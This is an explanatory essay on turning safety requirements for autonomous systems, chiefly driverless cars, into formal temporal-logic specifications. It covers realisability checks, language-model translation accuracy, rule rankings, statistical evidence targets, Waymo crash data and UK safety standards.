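In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) show how much judgement that step takes. They translated 146 requirements that other researchers had derived from a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people dress. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the task. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another. A "high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. These numbers came from the expert's experience of laboratory experiments. The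 0.9 seems low, since a robot that missed one possible collision in ten would meet it. "Immediately" was the most common timing, but in the logic it means only "in the same time step", so it does not guarantee that a real robot stops without delay.

The 146 requirements became 117 distinct ones, partly because different hazards had led to the same rule. The number can also rise. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) started with 14 requirements for an aircraft engine controller and ended with 42 after talking to the manufacturer's engineers and studying its test cases.

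### Signal temporal logic and its score

Temporal logic adds statements about time to ordinary logic. "Always *p*" means that *p* holds at every moment, and "eventually *p*" means that it holds at some moment, now or later. In linear temporal logic (LTL), the best-known version, *p* is a statement that is either true or false at each step, such as "the light is red". Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured quantities and puts time limits on the operators. If *h* is the gap in seconds, the developer's rule becomes

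always ( if *h* < 2, then eventually within 6 seconds *h* ≥ 2 ).

STL also gives each formula a numerical score, often called its robustness, which is positive if the recording satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The score follows from a few rules:

- A comparison such as *h* ≥ 2 scores its margin, *h* − 2.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
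- "Always" takes the lowest score in its time interval, and "eventually" takes the highest.

"If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so the score of the part in brackets at each moment is the best margin from then until six seconds later. "Always" takes the worst of these scores. The table shows an invented recording, sampled every two seconds, in which another car cuts in shortly before the four-second mark.

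| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap *h* (s) | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Margin *h* − 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Best margin within 6 s | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | – | – |

The last three entries are blank because their six-second windows run past the end of the recording. The lowest value in the bottom row is 0.1, so the car barely satisfies the rule. If the gap at ten seconds had been 1.9 instead of 2.1, the score would have been −0.1. The same recording would score −0.8 under the simpler rule "always *h* ≥ 2", because that rule allows no time to recover.

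A score is more useful than a pass or fail because engineers can search for the scenarios in which it is lowest, and a planner can try to raise it. A runtime monitor can also evaluate the same formula during operation, as in the ground-robot tools described in *IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026). However, margins in different units, such as 0.1 seconds and 0.1 metres, are not comparable, yet a formula that joins two requirements with "and" takes the lower of the two numbers as its score.

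The formula also permits something its author probably did not intend. A car could follow at a gap of 0.3 seconds for five seconds, drop back for an instant, close up again, and repeat this indefinitely. Adding a rule against accelerating while the gap is below two seconds would prevent most of this.

### Checks before there is a system

Once the requirements are formulas, engineers can check them for faults before anyone builds a car. The simplest check is for consistency, meaning that at least one possible course of events satisfies all the requirements together. "Always stop at a red light" and "never stop on this road" are inconsistent if the road has a light that turns red.

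Realisability is stricter than consistency. Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021), in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, define the check as determining whether some implementation could always meet the requirements, whatever its environment does. "Always keep a two-second gap" is consistent because a car can meet it on the many drives where nobody cuts in. But no moving car can guarantee it, because another driver can cut in at any moment.

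The version with six seconds to recover is realisable on its own, because the car could slow to a crawl if vehicles kept cutting in. At that speed, even a few metres is a gap of more than two seconds, but nobody would want the car to drive this way. German law also forbids driving so slowly, without good reason, that the car impedes traffic. If a developer adds that rule without the exception for good reason, other drivers can force the car to break one of the two rules.

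Some tools can construct such a scenario. *Spectra* (2019) describes a specification language and its tools, and calls the scenario a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to force any system to violate the specification. The tools can also find a smallest set of requirements that is unrealisable by itself. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) gives the example of a controller that shares a resource between two users. The controller must eventually grant each user's request, but must grant nothing while an outside signal is off, so it cannot comply if the signal stays off. Each user's rule conflicts with the rule about the signal, so the engineer has two conflicts to resolve.

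One remedy is to add an assumption about the environment, for instance that the signal always comes back on, or that vehicles cut in at least ten seconds apart. This makes the requirements realisable, but the guarantee then applies only where the assumption is true. An engineer could make almost any rule realisable by assuming that the difficult cases never occur.

A rule of the form "if A, then B" is vacuously true whenever A is false. For example, a rule about speeds above 130 km/h can never fail in a car that another requirement limits to 80 km/h. Before the system is built, engineers can check whether the other requirements and assumptions allow A to happen. Later, they need to check that A happened during the tests, because a car that drove on an empty road would pass a rule about the gap to the car ahead without being tested on it. *Formal Requirements Validation*, a page from VALU3S,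 a European research project on verification, lists vacuity and realisability among the useful checks. It notes that finding faults in requirements early can save a lot of money, but that interpreting the results of the checks takes expertise.

Chakraborty and colleagues ran the realisability check on the requirements for their dressing robot and found a real conflict. One rule required the robot to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately. Two others required it to use more than one kind of input before confirming if speech was incomplete or the room was noisy. When an ambiguous command came in a noisy room, the robot could not obey both. They propose a new wording but do not report whether it removed the conflict. The checker also found many requirements unrealisable because nobody had described the robot's starting state. It ran out of time on some groups of requirements and had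 to ignore probabilities. A requirement set that passes may therefore still contain conflicts.

### German motorway rules as formulas

In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) translated six German rules for dual carriageways into LTL. For each rule, they separated the situation in which it applies from the behaviour it requires, and added any legal exceptions to the description of the situation. They then had to define terms that the law leaves open.

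| Rule | What the law leaves open | Definition used |
|---|---|---|
| Do not pass on the right | How dense traffic must be for the exception to apply | At least eight vehicles within 20 m |
| Overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed | How much higher | 10 km/h |
| Do not speed up while another vehicle overtakes | When a vehicle is overtaking, and what counts as speeding up | A vehicle on the left within 3 m; acceleration above 0.5 m/s² |
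| Keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front | How quickly the driver reacts | 1 second |
| Do not endanger traffic behind when changing lanes | What counts as endangering it | Less than a safe distance to the vehicle behind |
| Merge alternately where a lane ends | Where the end of the lane begins | The last 55 m at the German site, 20 m at the Chinese one |

The 10 km/h figure comes from a court ruling about lorries, and Esterle and colleagues applied it to cars because they found no other. Courts had also settled what "overtaking" means, since the law does not define it.

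They tested the formulas on recordings of human drivers at two merging sites, one in Germany and one in China. German drivers were too close to the vehicle in front about 8% of the time, and Chinese drivers about 4%. At both sites, roughly one lane change in four left less than a safe distance to the vehicle behind. About 1% of vehicles at the German site broke the merging rule, compared with more than 2% at the Chinese site.

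It is hard to tell how much of this is due to bad driving and how much to the definitions. Esterle and colleagues found many more violations of the safe distance than an earlier study, and attribute the difference to their allowance for reaction time. They also used the recordings to debug the formulas, reasoning sensibly that a rule nearly everybody breaks is probably wrong. The sites were chosen for their dense traffic, so the rates will not apply to ordinary motorway driving, and the Chinese drivers were not subject to German law. Still, the general finding is not unusual. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found frequent violations of both the speed limit and the safe distance in recordings published by Waymo, a driverless-car company.

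A developer therefore cannot take the numbers from the law, and copying them from human drivers would mean accepting some tailgating. A car that always kept the stricter distance might struggle to merge in heavy traffic. The formulas are more useful for comparison, because engineers can apply the same definition to a driverless car and to the human drivers around it.

### Translation by language models

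Translating requirements by hand takes weeks, so several groups have tried language models. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, with two worked examples in the prompt. Each model translated each requirement five times, and Newcomb and Ochoa judged the resulting 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2.

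Newcomb and Ochoa counted only two syntax errors in the models' formulas. More often, part of the requirement was missing (32 cases) or the model had defined a basic term badly (29 cases). In 23 cases the formula could be true even though the system had violated the requirement, and 18 formulas lacked an expected temporal operator.

Newer models do better, at least on simpler material. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on three sets of English sentences, with one run each, and compared them with their own much smaller translator, which can run on board a robot. A program checked whether each formula was logically equivalent to the intended one.

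| Test set | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small onboard translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions to a mobile robot | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| 1,992 sentences with nested conditions | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| 599 commands to a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The rover commands follow a fixed set of patterns, which probably explains the high scores. The nested sentences, like many safety rules, have conditions inside other conditions. They come from *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), which found that success falls as the formula gets larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English sentence has a less consistent effect. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), an earlier study of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, found a similar weakness in an older model, GPT-4o, which identified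 the basic statements well but struggled to combine them into the right overall logic.

These tests may overstate how well the models would do on a real project, because most omit the step of connecting each term to something the system can measure. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) included that step and reported a severe drop in accuracy. Translating requirements into structured English first seems to help. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) cites a study in which an intermediate form of this kind improved correctness by 18–43% over direct translation. Structured English also gives the reviewer a sentence to read instead of a formula.

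### Well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning

Software can guarantee that a formula is well-formed, but it has no comparable way to guarantee that the formula means what was intended. The small translator in the table above can produce only well-formed formulas, yet a third of its answers on the nested sentences were wrong.

One requirement in Newcomb and Ochoa's test allowed manual override except under two named conditions. A typical answer from the models was the formula "always, if automatic control is selected and neither condition holds, then permit override at the next step". This formula restricts only what happens when neither condition holds, so a system that also permits override under both conditions would satisfy it. A correct formula would forbid override whenever either condition holds. Only 17% of the models' answers to this requirement were correct.

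The word "until" causes a less obvious problem, because the standard "until" operator in LTL also requires the second event to happen at some point. If "The car shall stay stopped until the light turns green" is translated with this operator, the formula requires the light to turn green, and a car that waits forever at a broken light violates it. Whoever wrote the requirement probably meant a weaker version of the operator, which lets the car wait indefinitely.

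A reviewer can catch both mistakes by writing down a few short sequences of events, deciding which ones the requirement ought to forbid, and evaluating the formula on each. Examples of violations are especially useful, because a formula that is too weak still accepts all the good behaviour, so only a violation can reveal the problem. The person deciding which sequences to forbid has to know what the requirement was for, but doesn't need to be able to read logic.

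Automated checks can reduce the work. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want developers to check model-written specifications for syntax, satisfiability, a traceable link to a system requirement, and agreement with observed behaviour. Developers can also have a model translate a formula into English and back, then compare the result with the original. Schön and colleagues used a check of this kind to filter training data and kept 7,488 of 7,780 sentences. But if the same model does both translations, it may misread a phrase the same way twice.

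Expert review can also miss errors. Two experts checked every requirement for the dressing robot, one for its meaning and one for its use of FRET. One original requirement told the robot to listen for the user's voice while giving audio feedback, and another told it to stop the audio when the user spoke. Both became the same formula, which requires the audio to stop once the robot detects speech. The formula doesn't require the robot to listen, so a robot that never detected any speech would satisfy it vacuously.

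### When rules conflict

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a lane with a solid line on its left, in a country that drives on the right. A car behind it has to reach its destination, must not hit the van, and must not cross the line. If the van stays there, the car cannot satisfy all three requirements.

One solution is to write an exception into the rule. Britain's Highway Code, for example, allows drivers to cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is safe. This works well for cases that lawmakers have foreseen, but the list of exceptions can grow long, and each new exception may conflict with another rule.

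The alternative is to rank the rules in what researchers call a rulebook. Each rule has a measure of how badly a planned path would break it, and the car compares paths on the highest-ranked rule first. If two paths are equal on that rule, it compares them on the next one. In this invented example, the car needs a margin of at least four seconds to oncoming traffic and may wait up to 20 seconds behind an obstruction.

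| Option | Shortfall in safety margin | Waiting beyond 20 s | Distance across the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 2 s | 0 s | 15 m |
| Wait 12 s for a gap, then cross | 0 s | 0 s | 15 m |
| Wait 5 min for the van to leave | 0 s | 280 s | 0 m |

If safety ranks first, waiting second and the line third, the car waits for a gap and crosses the line. If the line ranks above waiting, the car stays behind the van for five minutes. The 20-second allowance matters as much as the ranking, because in a strict order no improvement on a lower rule makes up for any loss on a higher one. Without the allowance, a car with waiting ranked above the line would cross to save a single second.

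A rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. If it leaves two rules unranked relative to each other, several paths may be acceptable, and the developer then needs some other way to choose among those paths.

Software can find conflicts between requirements that people then have to settle. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) describes a tool that looks for conflicts among social, legal and ethical rules. In nine case studies, including a driverless car and a dressing robot, it found 20 conflicts, each involving two or three rules. It took less than a minute per case and showed the people responsible the situation in which the rules clashed, so that they could discuss which should take priority.

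Some of these decisions are political. Ranking the rules might mean weighing risk to passengers against risk to cyclists, or a small danger to one person against a long delay for hundreds. A rulebook ensures that the car applies the chosen order consistently, but it doesn't justify that order. Esterle and colleagues found a conflict of this kind in the law. Traffic on a German motorway has the right of way over vehicles joining it, but where a lane ends, drivers must let vehicles merge in turn. The regulations don't make either rule an exception to the other, and courts often divide the blame after a collision. Esterle and colleagues think a future version of the regulations should settle this, which seems preferable to each manufacturer choosing its own order. An explicit ranking at least lets the public see and dispute the choice, which is much harder when it is implicit in a trained network.

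### Determinism and calculated risk

Topcu and colleagues suggest determinism as one requirement for autonomous systems, because it helps engineers trace a failure to its cause. They define it as performing the same action in a given state, whatever the context. They add that some circumstances may call for "calculated and adjustable risks" in return for better performance, but do not explain how to combine such risks with determinism.

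Whether determinism is a reasonable requirement depends on what counts as the state. If the state leaves out the road surface, determinism would require a car to brake at the same distance on ice as on dry asphalt, which is dangerous. If it includes everything the software uses, such as sensor data, memory and settings, determinism is reasonable and still allows the level of risk to be adjusted. Suppose a car turns across oncoming traffic only when the gap is at least six seconds, and its operator may reduce this to five in heavy traffic. The software can be deterministic at either setting if the setting is part of the state. Further requirements then need to specify the lowest permitted setting, who may change it, and how the system records the change.

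The two aims conflict more seriously if the car adjusts its risk level by learning in service, because the same sensor data may then lead to a different action a week later. Random choices are less of a problem, because software usually generates them from a starting number, called a seed, and anyone who has the seed can reproduce the choices.

Even deterministic software does not produce repeatable outcomes, because two drives along the same road never give the cameras identical images and other road users behave differently each time. A small difference can reverse a decision. If the measured gap is 6.1 seconds on one run and 5.9 on the next, the same program makes the turn on the first run and waits on the second. One successful run on a test track is therefore weak evidence.

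Making software repeatable also takes some effort. When several processors share a calculation, they may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Messages between components can also arrive in a different order. Developers can enforce a set order, though this usually slows the software. That may be worthwhile for testing, because an engineer who corrects a fault wants to know that the correction, rather than chance, changed the result.

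Determinism makes failures easier to study but not less likely. A deterministic fault can recur across a whole fleet whenever the same conditions arise. The Cruise taxi pulled over because it misclassified a collision as a side impact, and every car with that software presumably followed the same rule.

Good records can provide much of the help in tracing failures that Topcu and colleagues want from determinism. Engineers could replay the moments before a crash from a log, which would need to contain the sensor data, the software version, the settings, any random seeds, and the order and timing of messages. A suitable requirement might be that replaying the log must reproduce the car's commands, which developers can test on ordinary drives. Regulators increasingly require data recorders, but a recorder built to establish who was in control may not store enough for a replay.

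Storage is the main practical limit on recording data. One high-definition camera generates about 670 gigabytes an hour before compression, and a driverless car has many cameras. Developers can keep full data only for the period around an unusual event and store a summary of the rest.

The summary is more useful if it includes the scores for each component's requirements. In the braking example, if the log shows that perception reported the pedestrian at 15 metres instead of the required 23, either perception broke its guarantee or its assumption failed because the pedestrian had stepped out from behind a van. If the report came in time but the braking command followed 0.8 seconds later instead of within 0.2, the fault was in planning. Engineers can draw these conclusions without a replay, even if the software is not deterministic.

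A replay cannot fully show what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Once the corrected software brakes earlier than the original did, the recorded images no longer match the car's position, and the recording doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted to the earlier braking. From that point, engineers have to rely on a simulation and its assumptions about how people behave.

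## Numerical safety targets and the evidence they demand

A log can show whether a car met its requirements on one drive, but safety goals usually concern how often something goes wrong over millions of drives. Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. To test such a target, engineers need to know what event to count, how to measure exposure, what rate is acceptable and how confident they must be in the result. The example gives a rate and a unit of exposure but doesn't define an accident or give a confidence level.

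The definition of the event can greatly change the result. US companies that operate driverless cars have to report any contact that allegedly causes damage or injury, however slight. Waymo estimates that, excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of its driverless taxis' reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers fail to report an estimated 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. Comparing all the contacts companies report with the crashes human drivers report to the police would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

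A company should compare its fleet's crash rate with the number of crashed vehicles per mile, not the number of crashes per mile. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed after 100 miles. A company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so its own rate is per vehicle. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that used the crash figure as its benchmark would make its fleet look about 70% more dangerous than it is.

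### How much driving a target requires

Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance of driving *n* hours without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. To show with confidence *C* that the rate is below *r*, testers have to drive for long enough that a car with rate *r* would have had only a 1 − *C* chance of a clean record. This gives

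e^(−*rn*) = 1 − *C*, so *n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*r*.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets a target failure rate takes about 3 divided by that rate in failure-free hours, since −ln(0.05) is about 3. A target of one accident per million hours therefore requires about 3 million hours without an accident, or 342 years for one car driving day and night. The target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour in the lane-keeping study by Shahbeigi and colleagues would require 300 million hours. The 95% means that a car that missed the target would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that long without a failure, not that the car has a 95% chance of meeting the target.

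The best-known calculation of this kind is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. *Driving to Safety* used the 2013 rates for American drivers as benchmarks and calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to answer three questions with 95% confidence.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
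|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. The 11 billion miles are needed because a small difference between the rates of two rare events is hard to detect, and because the test is designed to give a car that really is 20% safer an 80% chance of passing.

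The 275 million mile figure assumes no deaths. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would have only a 5% chance of covering that distance without one. Even a car ten times safer would have about a one in four chance of a death. If one death occurs, reaching the same 95% confidence requires about 435 million miles in total.

In a mailing-list exchange in December 2025, Philip Koopman called the RAND paper dated and said researchers had since explored many limits to such calculations. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that neither the questions nor the calculations were out of date, and that aerospace researchers had reached the same conclusion almost 25 years before RAND. Ladkin seems right about the arithmetic, but fleets have grown far beyond the hundred cars RAND assumed. Waymo alone had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

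The independence assumption is also open to doubt, for the same reason that successive camera frames are not independent. If a fleet covers the same streets every day, each extra mile provides less evidence than the formula implies. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops a method for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent.

Leahy and colleagues also point out that collecting this much data means putting an unverified system on the road for a long time, so they want engineers to refine such targets into component requirements first. Direct testing is feasible for less demanding targets. A farm vehicle allowed to fail once in a thousand miles needs to drive only about 3,000 miles without a failure in testing.

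### Software updates and prior evidence

The formula assumes that the car stays the same, but developers often update driverless cars. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test miles as support for a reliability claim only if the car ran the same version of the software. Under a strict reading, each update resets the count to zero, so a company that released new software every month would have to drive 275 million miles a month.

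Discarding all earlier evidence seems excessive when an update changes very little, and Bayesian methods can preserve some of it. The assessor starts with a probability that the car is safe enough, based on design reviews, simulation and similar systems, and revises it as the miles accumulate. But the calculation normally needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify those probabilities in detail. When deaths are rare or absent, arbitrary choices among them can determine the answer.

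*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. Many detailed sets of probabilities fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

Let *p* be the death rate that the developer wants to claim, *ε* the much lower rate that the engineers aimed for, and *θ* the prior confidence that they achieved it. If nobody dies in *n* miles, the least favourable case is that the car's rate is either exactly *ε*, with probability *θ*, or just above *p*. The confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is then

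*θ*e^(−*εn*) / [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)].

Setting this to 95% gives

*n* = ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*).

If *p* is RAND's human death rate and *ε* is a hundredth of it, 90% prior confidence reduces the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million, while 10% prior confidence raises it to 476 million.

The saving depends heavily on the prior. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs the 69 million miles only to reach the required 95%, and one who starts at 95% would need no driving at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on the record of similar systems and on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a stop. That is reasonable where such a record exists, but few driverless cars have been in service long enough to provide one. Deaths also sharply increase the mileage the method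 requires. To claim a rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, a developer with 90% prior confidence would need 79 billion miles, compared with RAND's 5 billion for the same claim.

For an update, the assessor also states how likely it is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, more than the old version needed from the start. The original 90% belief was about the old version, and it applies to the new one only through the weaker claim that the new one is no worse. Even a small doubt about an update therefore adds millions of miles, so a developer needs strong evidence from regression tests (which check that an update hasn't broken anything)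 before it can reuse old miles.

Two papers from August 2026 show that this work is unfinished. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses a similar method for a car that moves to a new area. It finds that the benefit of earlier miles levels off, and it leaves software updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records only the total of four failures, the assessor cannot tell how many were missed dangers. They show that even assessors who try to make cautious assumptions about the missing detail can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

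Another option is to build confidence in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which safe driving by a small fleet justifies a limited prediction about the near future, which in turn justifies a somewhat larger fleet. Expanding the fleet gradually limits the harm if the early confidence was misplaced.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the largest comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. It covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026. The crash counts come from Waymo's mandatory reports to the federal road-safety regulator and include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault.

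The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and, because crash rates vary within a city, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that go unreported.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
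| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The difference is too large for chance to explain, and without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Injuries at intersections fell by 96%, but injuries in rear-end collisions fell by only 48%. A driverless car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, but it has less control over being hit from behind.

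Outside researchers have found a smaller benefit when counting a broader range of crashes. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because they cover different kinds of crash and Waymo's data run 18 months longer.

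Several limits affect what the comparison shows:

- It covers surface streets in cities with little snow, so it provides no evidence about freeways or winter driving.
- It does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.
- It pools every software release since the service began, so it cannot show whether the latest one is as safe as its predecessors.
- The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in older cars.

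Waymo uses a safety case and a set of pre-release tests, rather than these crash data, to decide whether a new release is safe enough. It uses the data later to check whether those methods work.

The data also provide little evidence about deaths alone. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would therefore fall just short of showing, with 95% confidence, that the cars match the average driver. This comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and every kind of vehicle. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant one.

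Counting serious injuries and deaths together is more informative. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that caused either, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. If the benchmark is accurate, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths too, because most of the factors that make a crash fatal also make serious injury likely. But this assumes that driverless cars have no rare fault that is unusually likely to kill. Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This also supports expecting fewer deaths, but only in crashes that human drivers have already had.

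### Which human driver to match

In 2022 the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advise on legal reform, proposed three possible safety standards for driverless cars. The first would require a car to be safer than the average driver, the second as safe as a competent and careful driver, and the third as safe as a driver who is never at fault in a crash.

The average is the easiest of these to measure, since governments already record crashes and mileage. But it is a low standard, because it includes people who drive while drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the US. If a careful driver's death rate were half the average, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 550 million miles without a death to show that they matched it, twice the distance needed for the average.

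Nobody knows how often a competent and careful driver crashes. In some of its safety tests, Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. The competent and careful driver is therefore more useful for judging how a car behaves in a particular situation than for setting a statistical target.

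A standard of no at-fault crashes requires a rate of zero, which no amount of driving can prove. Courts or insurers would also have to decide who was at fault, sometimes years after the crash. And a car can contribute to a crash without being legally to blame, for example if it brakes hard for no reason and the driver who hits it from behind is held responsible.

Respondents to the Law Commissions agreed that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but not on how much safer. The commissions therefore recommended that ministers choose the standard. The government of the time proposed "competent and careful", which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that driverless cars could meet this one. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 then required ministers to write a statement of safety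 principles. These principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to improve road safety overall.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from June 2026, contains a draft of ten principles. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times;
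3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with other road users, especially the most vulnerable;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design;
10. take account of the territory where they operate.

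The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and decided against it. British fleets will be too small for some years to produce statistically significant results. Crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems with their data. Crash statistics also arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons, and RAND's calculation supports the one about fleet size. In public workshops, people tended to describe careful driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics.

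None of the ten principles is yet a specification. "Adapt to the road and the weather", for example, sets no speed, distance or pass mark. ITS UK, the trade body for transport technology, supports the principles in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. British agencies have begun to supply some of these by adapting the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority defines a competent and careful driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Both approaches rely on examiners' judgement and on the assumption that a car that behaves well in an assessment will also have few crashes. The department states this assumption but does not test it.

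In its summary of 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, the Department for Transport reports that some people considered the "careful and competent" standard too low for machines that never get tired. Others warned that a higher standard would delay cars that could already save lives, and industry respondents said nobody had defined a measurable one. The department kept "careful and competent", which the 2026 UN rules also use. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government does not appear to have published a response by early December.

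### A driver model with numbers

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorways. Its guidance makes the standard of a competent and careful driver calculable by including a simple model of how such a driver brakes when another vehicle cuts in.

| Step | Value in the model |
|---|---|
| The driver notices the cut-in | When the other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane |
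| The driver judges the risk | 0.4 s |
| The driver starts to brake | 0.75 s later |
| Braking reaches full force | After a further 0.6 s, at 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) |

Suppose a car is closing at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, on a vehicle that has cut in ahead of it. The gap shrinks by 9.6 metres before the model driver starts to brake, by 4.5 metres while the braking builds up, and by another 2.4 metres before the speeds match. If the gap is more than about 16.5 metres when the driver notices the cut-in, the model driver avoids a crash, so the system must too. If the gap is smaller, the crash is classed as one that a careful driver could not have prevented.

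This requirement is testable because engineers can stage the cut-in on a track or in simulation and calculate the correct answer beforehand. That answer depends on the assumed reaction time. One suggestion in the British call for evidence was that driverless cars should beat 1.6 seconds, which courts reportedly accept as a reasonable time for a person to perceive a danger and respond. If the model used 1.6 seconds instead of 1.15, a crash would count as avoidable only when the gap was at least about 20 metres, so assuming a slower driver makes the requirement easier to meet.

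The model is also undemanding for a computer. A system that started braking after 0.3 seconds could avoid a crash from about 9.5 metres, but a standard based on the model would not require this. The model driver is also less careful than a good human driver, because it reacts only once the other vehicle has moved sideways. An experienced driver may notice that a lorry is blocking that vehicle's lane and slow down in advance. The regulation's model covers cut-ins and a few other motorway situations, and nobody has comparable numbers for a busy city street.

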